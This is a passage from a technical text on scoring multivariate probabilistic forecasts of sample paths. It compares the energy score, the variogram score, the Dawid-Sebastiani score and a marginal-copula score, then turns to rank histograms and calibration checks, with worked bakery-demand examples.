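A threshold that depends on the outcome makes the score improper. If an evaluator sets the threshold just below the highest value that occurred in each period, every outcome crosses it, and a forecast that always predicts very high peaks gets the best score. Yao and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold to the highest value in the recent history before each forecast origin.

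## The energy score

An evaluator who has no particular functional in mind can score whole paths with the *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced as a generalisation of the CRPS. It has the same form as the distance formula for the CRPS, but the distances are now between paths:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here y is the actual path, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast P, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all horizons. With one horizon, this distance is the absolute difference, so the energy score equals the CRPS. If the forecast is a single path, the second term is zero and the score is the distance from that path to y. So the energy score, like the CRPS, can compare probabilistic forecasts with single-valued ones, as *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) points out.

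In the five-path ensemble, the first path (8, 9) is √(6² + 8²) = 10 away from the outcome (14, 17). The average distance to the outcome over the five paths is 5.89, and the average distance over all 25 ordered pairs of paths is 5.47. The energy score is the first average minus half the second, or 3.16. Reversing the order of the second column raises the score to 3.37 but leaves the marginal scores unchanged.

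### Why it is strictly proper

Suppose outcomes Y come from the distribution Q. The expected score of a forecast P then exceeds that of Q by

E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖,

which is known as the *energy distance* between P and Q. The score is strictly proper because this distance is never negative and is zero only if P = Q.

The energy score is a constant times the average CRPS of all weighted sums of a path's values whose squared weights add up to 1. (With two horizons the constant is π/2.) This is because the length of a vector is proportional to the average absolute value of its projections onto all directions, and projecting a path onto a direction gives one of these weighted sums. Each CRPS is lowest on average for the correct distribution of its weighted sum, and the distributions of all the weighted sums together determine the joint distribution. The energy score is therefore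 lowest on average only for the correct joint distribution.

In the normal example with a correlation of 0.8, the expected scores are:

| Quantity scored | Correct forecast | Independent forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either horizon alone (CRPS) | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0% |
| Sum of the horizons, divided by √2 (CRPS) | 0.757 | 0.771 | 2% |
| Difference of the horizons, divided by √2 (CRPS) | 0.252 | 0.310 | 23% |
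| Whole path (energy score) | 0.843 | 0.868 | 3% |

The independent forecast does worst on the difference between the horizons. But correlated values differ little, so the CRPS of that difference is small and adds little to the average.

Ignoring a correlation of 0.8 raises the energy score by about 3%. A fairly small bias of 0.25 standard deviations at both horizons would have the same effect, as would standard deviations that are 37% too large.

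### Computing it from an ensemble

For an ensemble of m paths, the estimate is

(1/m) Σ_i ‖x(i) − y‖ − (1/(2m²)) Σ_i Σ_j ‖x(i) − x(j)‖.

The fair version divides the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m², for the same reason as the fair CRPS. It gives 2.47 for the five-path ensemble and 2.66 for the reversed pairing. As with the CRPS, a perfect forecast's expected score is multiplied by 1 + 1/m without this correction. With ten paths, that is a 10% increase, more than three times the increase from ignoring the correlation in the normal example.

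The double sum requires m(m − 1)/2 distances, each over H horizons. The bakery's 1,000 paths over 14 days need 499,500 distances, or about 7 million squared differences, at every forecast origin. Sorting reduces the computation for the CRPS, but it doesn't help here because paths have no single sort order.

Ziel and Berk save computation by measuring only the m distances from each path to the next one in the table. The result is noisier but correct on average, provided the rows are in random order. Sorting the columns makes neighbouring rows almost identical, so the second term nearly vanishes. This may have affected one of their results, a comparison on airline passenger data between an ensemble and a version in which all horizons rise and fall together. The CRPS barely changed (28.28 and 28.32), while the energy score rose from 120.8 to 197.3. If they built the second version by sorting,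 much of the increase comes from the estimator.

Drawing the paths can take longer than scoring them. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, report a wind power application with 645 dimensions, ten paths and a year of hourly forecasts that took over 12 hours on eight processor cores. The score requires only about 300 million squared differences, which take seconds to compute, so simulation presumably took most of the time. Pinson and Tastu note that the computing time for sampling from a general normal distribution grows with the cube of the dimension.

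### The dispute over dependence

Pinson and Tastu doubted that the energy score is useful for evaluating dependence. They simulated 1,000 outcomes from a pair of correlated normal variables, scored forecasts with 1,000 draws each, and measured how much each kind of error raised the average score relative to a perfect forecast. With a true correlation of 0.8, forecasting the wrong correlation raised the score by less than 4%. They also derived the increase from forecasting independence when the true correlation is 1, which is 7.4% in two dimensions and below 15% in any number of dimensions. Real series are rarely perfectly correlated, so they expected much smaller increases in practice.

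They also reported that the score is about 50 times as sensitive to errors in the mean as to errors in the variance. But this factor comes from comparing the vertical scales of two graphs, and the graph for the mean includes errors of up to about 15 standard deviations, so we can infer little from it about the score's sensitivity to errors of realistic size.

In *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) agreed that the energy score's ability to detect wrong correlations is "somewhat limited". They simulated normal and Poisson variables in 5 and 15 dimensions and proposed the variogram score as an alternative.

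*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) used more realistic distributions, from eight models fitted to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each dataset. Each model took a turn as the true one and generated 5,000 outcomes per date. On average, the energy scores of all the models were 1.23 times that of the true one, compared with 2.79 times for the best-performing variogram score. When the true model had changing correlations, a wrong model got a better energy score than the true one on about 40% of single outcomes, compared with 31% to 32% for that variogram score. The models also differ in their marginals, so the results don't isolate the effect of dependence. The dependence is also between assets on one day, not between horizons.

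Ziel and Berk reject the percentage increase as a measure of sensitivity because adding a constant to every score changes the percentage without changing any ranking. Subtracting 0.8 from every score in the normal example turns the 3% increase into 58%. They argue that the score difference should instead be judged relative to its noise, which they do with the *Diebold-Mariano test*. The test divides the average score difference between two forecasts by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are conventionally significant. Because both forecasts face the same outcomes, much of the random variation in their scores cancels in the difference, so even a small difference can be significant.

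They repeated Pinson and Tastu's study with 512 outcomes and 16,384 paths per forecast and found the same small percentages. But when the true correlation was 0, a forecast correlation of 0.4 gave a test statistic of about 4, even though this error raises the expected energy score by only 0.5%. With a score designed for normal distributions, the statistic reached 4 at errors of nearly the same size.

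Their second study adapts Scheuerer and Hamill's to two dimensions. The true correlation is 0.71, and they chose six errors that are equally serious by another standard, the expected log-likelihood. For the energy score, they are far from equal:

| Error in the forecast | Increase in expected energy score |
|---|---|
| Mean 0.77 too high at both horizons | 27% |
| Mean 0.32 too high at one horizon and 0.32 too low at the other | 7.1% |
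| Standard deviations 62% too large | 7.3% |
| Standard deviations 31% too small | 2.7% |
| Correlation 0 | 2.1% |
| Correlation 0.89 | 0.4% |

With 256 outcomes and 8,192 paths per forecast, the average test statistic still ranged from about 3 to 8, so the energy score detected all six errors.

In a third study, a household takes one shower each morning, at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, which adds a peak of 5 to its electricity use in that hour. One wrong forecast gives each hour an independent one-third chance of a peak. Its marginals are correct, but it predicts no shower on 30% of mornings and three showers on 4%. With only 32 outcomes, the energy score's average test statistic was at least about 4 for this and every other wrong forecast tested. The paper concludes that the energy score should be preferred for multivariate forecasts.

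Ziel and Berk show that the energy score can distinguish the true distribution from a wrong one, given enough outcomes and very large ensembles. But an evaluator usually has to choose between imperfect forecasts. In the normal example, a forecast with the correct correlation and a bias of 0.3 at both horizons scores worse than an unbiased forecast that ignores the correlation. More data would only make that ranking more certain, and it may be the wrong ranking for a user whose decision depends on the difference between the two days.

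### Why short-range dependence counts for little

Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, explains where the low weight on dependence comes from. The squared distance between two paths is a sum of H terms, one per horizon. Let S be the average of these terms, so that the distance is √H × √S. The mean of S, written ν², depends only on the marginals. Correlations between horizons affect only how much S varies around its mean. If only nearby horizons are correlated, this variance is γ²/H for some constant γ², because averaging over many horizons cancels most of the variation. The square root is a curved function, so the variation lowers the average distance slightly:

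E√S ≈ ν − γ²/(8Hν³).

The first term contains the means and variances. Short-range correlations appear only in the second, which is smaller by a factor of about 1/H.

For two normal distributions that are close together, with nearly uncorrelated horizons and a common standard deviation λ, the energy distance is approximately

(1/√(8H)) × [ ‖μ‖²/λ + (2‖Δ‖² + (tr Δ)² − ‖μ‖⁴) / (8Hλ³) ].

Here μ is the difference between the means and Δ is the difference between the covariance matrices. ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ, and tr Δ is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the errors in the variances. If every variance is wrong by the same amount v, the term (tr Δ)² is H²v². If the covariances between neighbouring time steps are wrong by v instead, 2‖Δ‖² is only about 4Hv². The covariance errors therefore contribute about 4/H as much, which is 29% for the bakery's 14 days and 2.4%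 for a week of hourly forecasts. Variance errors get this extra weight only if they have the same sign, since otherwise they cancel in tr Δ.

Langmore checked the formula by simulation in 16, 32 and 64 dimensions. It fitted normal distributions well, but its covariance part failed for very heavy-tailed ones. He concludes that a model trained to minimise the energy score will match the means more precisely than the covariances.

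When dependence is long-range and the covariances are wrong between all pairs of horizons, the error's relative effect on the energy score does not shrink as H grows, because 2‖Δ‖² grows with H², as fast as (tr Δ)². This agrees with Pinson and Tastu's bound, which rises with the dimension because it assumes perfect correlation throughout. By contrast, a correlation of 0.8^k between days k apart fades quickly. Ignoring it over 100 days raises the expected energy score by only about 0.4%, but raises the CRPS of the 100-day total by about 15%.

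### Scaling, increments and the exponent

The horizons with the largest spread dominate the energy score, even more than they dominate an average CRPS, because the distance squares the differences. For a 14-day random walk, the second week accounts for 73% of the expected squared distance and the first day for 1%. This dominance also makes the score less sensitive to dependence between horizons. If the standard deviation at the second horizon of the normal example were 10 instead of 1, ignoring the correlation would raise the score by 0.3% instead of 3%.

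An evaluator can fix this by dividing the paths and the outcome at each horizon by a fixed scale, such as the standard deviation of past changes over the same number of days. The score stays strictly proper because the transformation is reversible. The scale must not come from the forecast being scored. If an evaluator divides the CRPS of a normal forecast by the forecast's own standard deviation, an extremely wide forecast beats the perfect one, with less than half its expected score.

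Other reversible transformations shift weight towards dependence. The energy score stays the same if one reorders the horizons in the paths and the outcome alike, so it makes no use of the fact that Monday comes just before Tuesday. Scoring *increments*, meaning the first value followed by the day-to-day changes, does use the order. Another option is *whitening*, a linear transformation that makes the horizons uncorrelated with equal variances. Langmore describes it as standard practice before hypothesis tests and optimisation. An evaluator has to estimate it from past data, but the table below uses the true correlation, which is the ideal case. It shows the increase in the expected energy score for two faulty forecasts of the normal example:

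| What the evaluator scores | Forecast that ignores the correlation | Forecast with a bias of 0.25 at both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| First value and change | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Whitened values | 9.8% | 1.7% |

Scoring increments penalizes wrong dependence more and constant bias less. Over 14 days, a forecast that is always five loaves too high has an error in only the first of its 14 increments, although its total is 70 loaves too high. Scoring increments suits users who care about how demand changes from day to day, but it is a poor choice for ordering flour, which depends on the total.

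Gneiting and Raftery's definition also allows the evaluator to raise every distance to a power β between 0 and 2. The score is strictly proper if the expected values of these powers are finite, which a small β helps to ensure for heavy-tailed data. At β = 2, the score becomes the squared distance from the forecast's mean path to the outcome, so all forecasts with the correct mean get the same score. In the normal example, changing β from its usual value of 1 doesn't make the score more sensitive to dependence. Ignoring the correlation raises the score by 2.4% at β = 0.5, 2.9% at β = 1 and 2.0% at β = 1.5.

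## The variogram score and other scores aimed at dependence

An evaluator who wants dependence to count for more than it does in the energy score can use the *variogram score*, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. For each pair of horizons, it compares the distance between the two outcomes with the average distance between the two values along the forecast's paths:

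VS_p(P, y) = Σ w_hk ( |y_h − y_k|^p − E|X_h − X_k|^p )², summed over all pairs h < k.

The evaluator chooses the power p, usually 0.5, 1 or 2, and the nonnegative weights w_hk. Many published versions count each pair twice, which doubles the score if w_hk = w_kh. The name comes from geostatistics, where a variogram describes how much measurements differ depending on the distance between the places they were taken.

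Each term is the squared error of a forecast mean. The true mean minimises the expected squared error, so each term is proper by the transformation principle from the section on path functionals, and so is the weighted sum. A wrong forecast raises the expected score of a pair by the squared difference between the forecast mean and the true mean.

In the normal example, the difference between the two horizons has variance 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. This variance is 0.4 for the correct correlation of 0.8 and 2 for independence. At p = 0.5, the average square root of the absolute difference is 0.654 under the correct forecast and 0.978 under the independent one. The correct forecast has an expected score of 0.077, which is the variance of the square root under that forecast. The independent forecast adds (0.978 − 0.654)² = 0.105, for a total of 0.182. Ignoring the correlation more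 than doubles the variogram score but raises the energy score by only 3%.

If the true correlation is −0.8, ignoring it raises the variogram score by only 10%. Ignoring an equally strong positive correlation raises the score more, because differences between values vary little when the values move together. CRPS-Sum is instead more sensitive to ignored negative correlation.

With an ensemble, the evaluator replaces the expectation with an average over paths. For the five-path ensemble and p = 0.5, the square root of the outcome's difference is √3 = 1.73. The average of the corresponding square roots over the paths is 1.25, so the score is (1.73 − 1.25)² = 0.23. Ziel and Berk print the estimator without the division by m, which would give 20.3. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (Chen, Lerch and colleagues, 2025) includes the division.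 As with the CRPS, using m paths multiplies a perfect forecast's expected score by 1 + 1/m.

The variogram score takes less computation than the energy score. The bakery's 14 days form 91 pairs, so scoring 1,000 paths takes 91,000 differences, compared with about 7 million for the energy score.

### Errors that leave the variogram score unchanged

Adding the same constant to the forecast at every horizon doesn't change the differences between horizons. If the bakery's forecast is 50 loaves too high every day, it gets the same variogram score as the corrected forecast. The score is therefore not strictly proper, although it is proper.

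Constant bias doesn't change the variogram score, and neither does adding a different random constant to each path, even though the random constants can make every marginal distribution far too wide. The score also ignores the direction of change because it uses absolute differences. A forecast of demand rising by 10 loaves a day, with symmetric noise around that trend, therefore gets the same score as one falling by 10 loaves a day with the same noise.

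An error in the variance can also cancel an error in the correlation. Suppose the outcome at every horizon is normal with variance 1 and every pair of horizons has a correlation of 0.8. A forecast that treats the horizons as independent with variance 0.2 gives every difference between horizons the correct variance of 0.4, so it gets the same expected variogram score as the true distribution, however many horizons there are.

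All of these forecasts have wrong marginals, which the average CRPS detects. Once the marginals are correct, the variogram score determines the correlations of a joint normal distribution, as long as every pair has a positive weight. At p = 0.5, the square root and the square cancel, so the score has the same units as the outcome. Changing those units therefore doesn't change the balance between the variogram score and the CRPS when they are added.

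### Choosing the power and the weights

The choice of p can change how two forecasts rank. At p = 0.5, the reversed pairing of the five-path ensemble scores 0.17 and beats the original pairing, which scores 0.23. At p = 1, the original pairing is better, scoring 1.96 against 6.76. The reversed pairing contains differences of 12 and 9, which raise the average distance at p = 1 but have less effect at p = 0.5, where the score uses their square roots.

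Pic and colleagues found p = 0.5 more informative than higher powers in simulations on a grid of 400 points. According to Chen and colleagues, Alexander and colleagues recommend in the published version of their work using 0.5 when forecasts are fairly accurate and 1 when they are moderately accurate. The R function *variogram_score_multivariate* uses 0.5 by default, and according to its documentation, lower powers make the score more robust to outliers.

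A calculation for the normal example shows that the best power also depends on the direction of the error. The table gives the share of single outcomes on which the wrong forecast gets a better score than the right one:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True correlation 0.8, forecast 0 | 29% | 20% | 8% |
| True correlation 0, forecast 0.8 | 36% | 44% | 56% |

In the last cell, the wrong forecast scores better than the right one more often than not, although the score is proper. The squared difference has a true mean of 2, but a few large values produce much of that mean, and on 56% of occasions the squared difference is closer to the wrong forecast's mean of 0.4. The right forecast still has the better average score because its margin is larger when it scores better. A lower power makes the distribution of differences less skewed, so the wrong forecast scores better less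 often.

With equal weights, distant pairs dominate the score if the series behaves like a random walk. For a perfect forecast of a 14-day random walk, pairs of neighbouring days make up 14% of all pairs but only 7% of the expected score at p = 0.5, and 0.4% at p = 2. Distant pairs may also contain little information about dependence. If the correlation between days k apart is 0.8^k, ignoring this correlation increases the score for two days a week apart by only 3% as much as for two neighbouring days.

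Scheuerer and Hamill therefore suggest weights that fall with distance, such as 1/k for days k apart. These weights raise the share of neighbouring days in the random walk from 7% to 26% at p = 0.5.

Pic and colleagues tested a more extreme version that combines only adjacent grid points. It detected errors in the smoothness of a simulated field better than the variogram score did, but it can't distinguish forecasts that differ only in their long-range dependence. They also averaged the energy score over small patches of the grid. This detected wrong dependence better than the energy score of the whole grid, but less well than the variogram score. For sample paths, a patch is a short run of consecutive days. If days k apart have correlation 0.8^k, any two neighbouring days match the normal example. Ignoring the correlation then raises the two-day energy score by 2.9%, but the energy score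 of 100 days together by only 0.4%.

### How the energy and variogram scores compare on financial models

Alexander and colleagues compared the energy score with three versions of the variogram score, using eight models fitted to financial data. They treated each model in turn as the true one, on 50 to 82 quarterly dates per dataset. The second column below averages over all the models and datasets. The third is for outcomes from a model with changing correlations.

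| Score | Average score relative to the true model's | Single outcomes on which a wrong model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 1.23 | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 2.79 | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 5.30 | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 78.13 | 50–54% |

The variogram score with p = 2 has by far the largest gap and the worst error rate, both because of a few extreme values. On one date, the average score of one wrong model was about 4,700 times that of the true model, whereas the largest such ratio for the energy score was 17. When Alexander and colleagues averaged over only 100 outcomes, every wrong model scored better than the true one on some dates at p = 2. At p = 0.5, the main confusion was between the true model and a near copy with constant correlations.

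Alexander and colleagues conclude that the variogram score with p = 0.5 generally works best, whereas Ziel and Berk prefer the energy score. The two studies set different tasks. Alexander and colleagues use daily returns, which have means close to zero, so the forecasts rarely contain the constant bias that the variogram score misses. Ziel and Berk included such a bias among their six errors, and the variogram score failed to detect it. Six of Alexander and colleagues' eight models also use the same kind of copula and differ mainly in their marginals, so the score's good error rate at p = 0.5 may come as much from its response to wrong variances as to wrong dependence.

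### The Dawid-Sebastiani and logarithmic scores

The *Dawid-Sebastiani score*, from 1999, uses the forecast's mean path μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance at each horizon and the covariance of each pair:

DSS(P, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalises wide forecasts. The second is the squared distance from the mean path to the outcome, relative to the forecast's variance in each direction. In the normal example, the determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for the correct forecast and 1 for the independent one. The second term averages 2 for both, so the expected scores are 0.98 and 2.00.

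Forecasts with the same means and covariances always get the same Dawid-Sebastiani score. In Ziel and Berk's shower example, electricity use peaks in exactly one of three hours, and one wrong forecast is a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. It gets the same score as the true distribution, even though it puts typical use in each hour at 1.7 when the true value is close to either 0 or 5.

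Overstated dependence, however, gets an enormous penalty. In the normal example, a forecast with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.8 has an expected score of 17, and one with a correlation of 0.999 has an expected score of 195. Such a forecast gives the difference between the two days a very small standard deviation, so actual differences are many standard deviations from the mean. On Ziel and Berk's airline data, the score rose from 96 to 683,635 when they made all horizons rise and fall together.

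The score also needs more paths than horizons. The deviations of m paths from their mean span at most m − 1 directions, so with m ≤ H the estimated covariance matrix has zero determinant and no inverse. Fourteen paths are too few for the bakery's 14 days, and 15 are barely better. For a perfect normal forecast over 14 days, estimating Σ from 20 paths raises the expected score by about 48, from 100 paths by 1.5, and from 1,000 paths by 0.1. Ignoring correlations of 0.8^k at lag k adds 13. Chen and colleagues, who score simulated paths of ten successive electricity prices with the energy, variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores, list the inversion of the covariance matrix as a major limitation. Their own model issues 10,000 paths, which avoids the problem.

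For normal forecasts, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is equivalent to the *logarithmic score*,

LogS(P, y) = −log f(y),

where f is the joint density of the forecast. (Ziel and Berk omit the minus sign, and without it the score would reward forecasts that gave the outcome a low density.) It is strictly proper for forecasts that have a density. In the normal example, it is 2.33 for the correct forecast and 2.84 for the independent one.

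An ensemble is a set of points and has no density. The evaluator could estimate one by counting the paths near the outcome, but with many horizons almost no paths are close to it. If 14 daily horizons are independent and the forecast is perfect, only about one path in 66 million lies within half a standard deviation of the outcome on every day. Any density estimate then depends mostly on the smoothing method. The evaluator can compute the logarithmic score if they have the model itself and it simulates step by step from known densities. The joint density is the product of the one-step densities, so the evaluator can feed in the actual outcomes one day at a time and add up the logarithmic scores of the one-step forecasts.

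### Ziel and Berk's marginal-copula score

None of these scores separates errors in the marginals from errors in the dependence. Ziel and Berk's *marginal-copula score* is an attempt to do so:

1. Compute a marginal score, such as the average CRPS over the horizons.
2. Replace every value in the table of paths with its rank in its column divided by m, which gives a level between 0 and 1. Replace the outcome at each horizon with its own level, u_h = F_h(y_h).
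3. Compute a multivariate score of these levels, preferably the energy score. This is the *copula score*.
4. Multiply the two scores.

Ziel and Berk multiply the CRPS by the copula score because the CRPS is in loaves and the copula score has no units. If they added the two, the balance between them would change if the bakery counted in dozens. Multiplying works only if the copula score is positive. In the normal example, a Dawid-Sebastiani score of the levels is −3.93 for the correct forecast, and multiplying the CRPS by a negative number would reward a higher CRPS. Ziel and Berk reject that combination as useless.

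Their airline data show what the separation offers. All three forecasts below come from autoregressive models, which predict each month from a weighted sum of earlier months:

| Forecast | Average CRPS | Copula energy score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 earlier months | 28.28 | 0.114 | 120.8 |
| 13 earlier months | 33.94 | 0.114 | 137.5 |
| 12 earlier months, all horizons rise and fall together | 28.32 | 0.304 | 197.3 |

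The energy score ranks the second forecast below the first but doesn't show why. The two components show that the second forecast's marginals are worse than the first's and its dependence is about equally good. The third forecast has the opposite fault, although 0.304 is probably too high. If the outcome levels are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a correct calculation can't give more than 0.24 for this forecast, so the estimator that may have inflated its energy score probably affected the 0.304 too.

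Step 2 is difficult because Ziel and Berk's proof that the score is strictly proper assumes that F_h is the true marginal distribution of the outcome, which nobody knows. They warn that using the forecast's own marginal instead can let a wrong forecast score better than the true one. For example, if a forecast is too wide, the outcomes fall near its middle, so their levels cluster around 0.5, which is close to most of the other levels.

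The effect is large enough to make the whole score improper. Suppose the outcomes at two horizons are independent standard normals, and a forecast correctly treats them as independent but gives each a standard deviation of 1.2. Its CRPS is 0.9% worse than that of the perfect forecast, but its copula energy score is about 10% better, so the product of the two is better. A slightly too large standard deviation always improves the product, because near the correct width the CRPS is almost flat while the copula score falls steadily as the forecast widens.

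To repair the score, Ziel and Berk rank the outcome levels at each horizon across all N forecast origins and replace the level with rank R by (2R − 1)/(2N). The levels are then evenly spread whatever the forecast's width. This removes the advantage of a forecast that is always too wide, but their theorem doesn't cover the repaired score, which depends on all the outcomes in the test period at once. Copula scores also still aren't comparable between forecasts that use different information. Suppose the two horizons are days that share a mean, which one forecaster knows and another doesn't. The two days are independent given the mean, but for the forecaster who doesn't know it they have a correlation of 0.5, because both contain the unknown mean. Both forecasts are correct given what each forecaster knows, but the less informed forecaster gets a slightly better copula score because levels that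 move together have a lower expected energy score.

Multiplying the scores is a separate problem. Five years later, Pic and colleagues repeat that a product of positive proper scores is proper, and don't discuss the unknown marginals. The claim fails if one multiplies the scores of each outcome. With the square of the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.078 for reporting 70% and 0.056 for reporting 57%. The marginal-copula score has the same fault even when the true marginals are known. Outcomes far from the centre have high copula scores, so they get more weight in the product, which favours forecasts that are somewhat too wide. Averaging each score over all origins before multiplying avoids the fault, because the true distribution minimises each average. Ziel and Berk's estimator subtracts the covariance between the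 two scores, apparently to correct for this.

An evaluator can also report the two scores separately instead of multiplying them. The copula score is most useful for comparing forecasts with identical marginals, such as several completions of the same quantiles, because every forecast then assigns the outcome the same probability levels. A forecaster choosing a copula for a quantile model has to make this comparison, although Ziel and Berk consider the case too narrow for practical needs.

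### A large percentage gap is not a powerful score

As with the energy score, percentage increases don't show which score detects errors best. For normal forecasts, the logarithmic score is half the Dawid-Sebastiani score plus a constant, so the two always rank forecasts identically and detect errors equally well. But ignoring the correlation in the normal example raises the logarithmic score by 22% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by 104%.

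In Ziel and Berk's simulations, forecasting a correlation of 0.3 when the true correlation was −0.8 raised the energy score by 5% and the marginal-copula score by 12%. But the energy score was better at detecting wrong correlations by the Diebold-Mariano test.

Stock (2022), in *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, also rejects the percentage increase as a sufficient measure and relies on the same test. He found that the energy score usually detects errors better when the exponent β on its distances is smaller than the standard 1. Judging by the percentage increase would have led to the opposite conclusion, since in the normal example it is smaller at β = 0.5 than at β = 1.

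## Calibration and sharpness at single horizons and along whole paths

Forecasts with different faults can get the same average loss, as the shifted forecast and the too-wide forecast did at level 0.9. Checking calibration directly shows which fault a forecast has, and with sample paths, the check at a single horizon requires only counting.

### Rank histograms

The *rank* of the outcome at horizon h is one plus the number of paths whose value lies below it, so it is a whole number from 1 to m + 1. At horizon 1 of the five-path ensemble, four of the five values lie below the outcome of 14, so the outcome has rank 5 out of 6. It has the same rank at horizon 2. If the outcome ties with some paths, the evaluator picks one of the tied positions at random. When the outcome and the paths all come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. A *rank histogram* plots how often each rank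 occurs across many origins, and for a calibrated forecast it is flat apart from random variation. With 100 origins and ten bars, a typical bar contains 7 to 13 outcomes.

An ensemble of 1,000 paths has 1,001 possible ranks, so the evaluator has to group them. They can't be split into ten equal groups, because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. The evaluator can instead use eleven groups of 91 ranks, or simulate 999 paths and use ten groups of 100.

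The shape of the histogram depends on the fault. The table shows where standard normal outcomes fall among the paths of four forecasts, each with a very large ensemble:

| Forecast | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 0.7 | 18% | 14% | 18% | U |
| Standard deviation 1.39 | 4% | 28% | 4% | Dome |
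| Mean 0.5 too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | Slopes down |

If the paths are too close together, too many outcomes land near or beyond the edges of the ensemble, making the histogram U-shaped. If the forecasts are too low, the histogram slopes up.

### Errors that a flat histogram hides

Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram. Suppose outcomes are standard normal, and each day the forecaster picks one of three faulty forecasts at random. One has a mean 0.5 too low, another has a mean 0.5 too high, and the third is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 1.3. Every tenth of the ranks still receives between 9.7% and 10.2% of the outcomes, because the two biased forecasts together produce a U-shaped histogram and the wide forecast produces a dome-shaped one that offsets it.

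Hamill also noted that bias that changes from case to case can produce a U shape. If the forecast is one unit too high on half of all days and one unit too low on the rest, each outer tenth of the forecast distribution gets 20% of the outcomes, slightly more than when the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.7. An evaluator who reads this as a lack of spread and widens the paths will flatten the histogram without removing the bias.

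The remedy is to draw separate histograms for groups of cases, such as weekdays and weekends, or days with high and low forecasts. The groups must depend only on information available at the forecast origin, because even a perfect forecast looks too low on days that turned out to have unusually high demand.

Biases can also change over time and cancel out over the whole test period. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, therefore recommend monitoring ranks with *e-values*. After each outcome, the evaluator multiplies a running total by (m + 1) × p, where p is the probability of the observed rank as estimated from earlier ranks. With five paths, if earlier outcomes suggest that rank 6 has a 30% chance, another rank 6 multiplies the total by 1.8. If the forecast is calibrated, each factor averages 1, and the total has at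 most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every forecast and stop at any time, which an ordinary significance test doesn't allow. The guarantee requires each earlier rank to be known before the next forecast, which is true for the bakery because its 14-day periods don't overlap.

### Coverage and quantile reliability

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. A calibrated 90% interval, from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, covers 90% of outcomes. An interval can have the right coverage and still be in the wrong place. With standard normal outcomes, a forecast with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.12 has an 80% interval that covers 80% of outcomes, but 17% fall below it and only 3% above. Checking each quantile separately reveals the bias.

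*t0* reports both checks for its forecasting model. At each of eleven quantile levels, the share of outcomes below the quantile was within 1.4 percentage points of that level. The intervals between pairs of quantiles were too narrow, with coverage 1.6 and 2.2 points below the nominal level. Errors at the two ends of an interval add up if the lower quantile is too high and the upper one too low.

Yao and colleagues measured the coverage of their path generator, PathFM, on 100 fev-bench tasks. With 512 independent paths, its nominal 90% intervals covered 86.5% of outcomes. Little of this gap is due to the finite number of paths. For a perfect forecast with m paths, the interval between two interpolated sample quantiles loses about 2/(m + 1) of its nominal coverage, which leaves 89.6% at 512 paths. The other three points must come from the model's distributions being too narrow or in the wrong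 place. Better sampling, which Yao and colleagues suggest, could therefore recover less than half a point. The number of paths matters much more in small ensembles. Going from 32 to 1,024 paths raised the coverage of their 80% intervals by 4 points, and a perfect forecast would gain nearly 5.

Other current models look better calibrated. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five time-series foundation models and found them generally neither overconfident nor underconfident, and better calibrated than two baselines. They tested calibration at single time steps. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that such conclusions can depend on the form of the forecasts, the horizon and the averaging method. If the bakery's 90% intervals cover 98% of outcomes in the first week and 82% in the second, their average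 coverage over the two weeks is exactly 90%.

A stricter check is whether each quantile value is right across the days when the forecaster issues it. Among all days with a 90% quantile of 226 loaves, demand should stay below 226 on nine days in ten. This property is called *auto-calibration*. A *reliability diagram* plots each forecast quantile against the quantile of the outcomes that followed it, and the points of an auto-calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal.

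### Splitting a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The same idea makes it possible to split an average score, such as the pinball loss or CRPS, into three parts. The evaluator computes three averages over the same outcomes:

- S, the score of the original forecasts;
- S_c, the score of *recalibrated* forecasts, which replace each forecast by what actually tended to follow it;
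- S_r, the score of a reference forecast that is the same every day and comes from the outcomes alone.

Then

S = (S − S_c) − (S_r − S_c) + S_r = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the forecasts were recalibrated without any new information. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast, because they distinguish between days. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Low miscalibration and high discrimination are good.

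Suppose the bakery forecasts a median of 180 loaves for three quiet Wednesdays and 220 for three busy ones. Demand is 187, 190 and 193 on the quiet days and 207, 210 and 213 on the busy ones. The recalibrated medians are 190 and 210.

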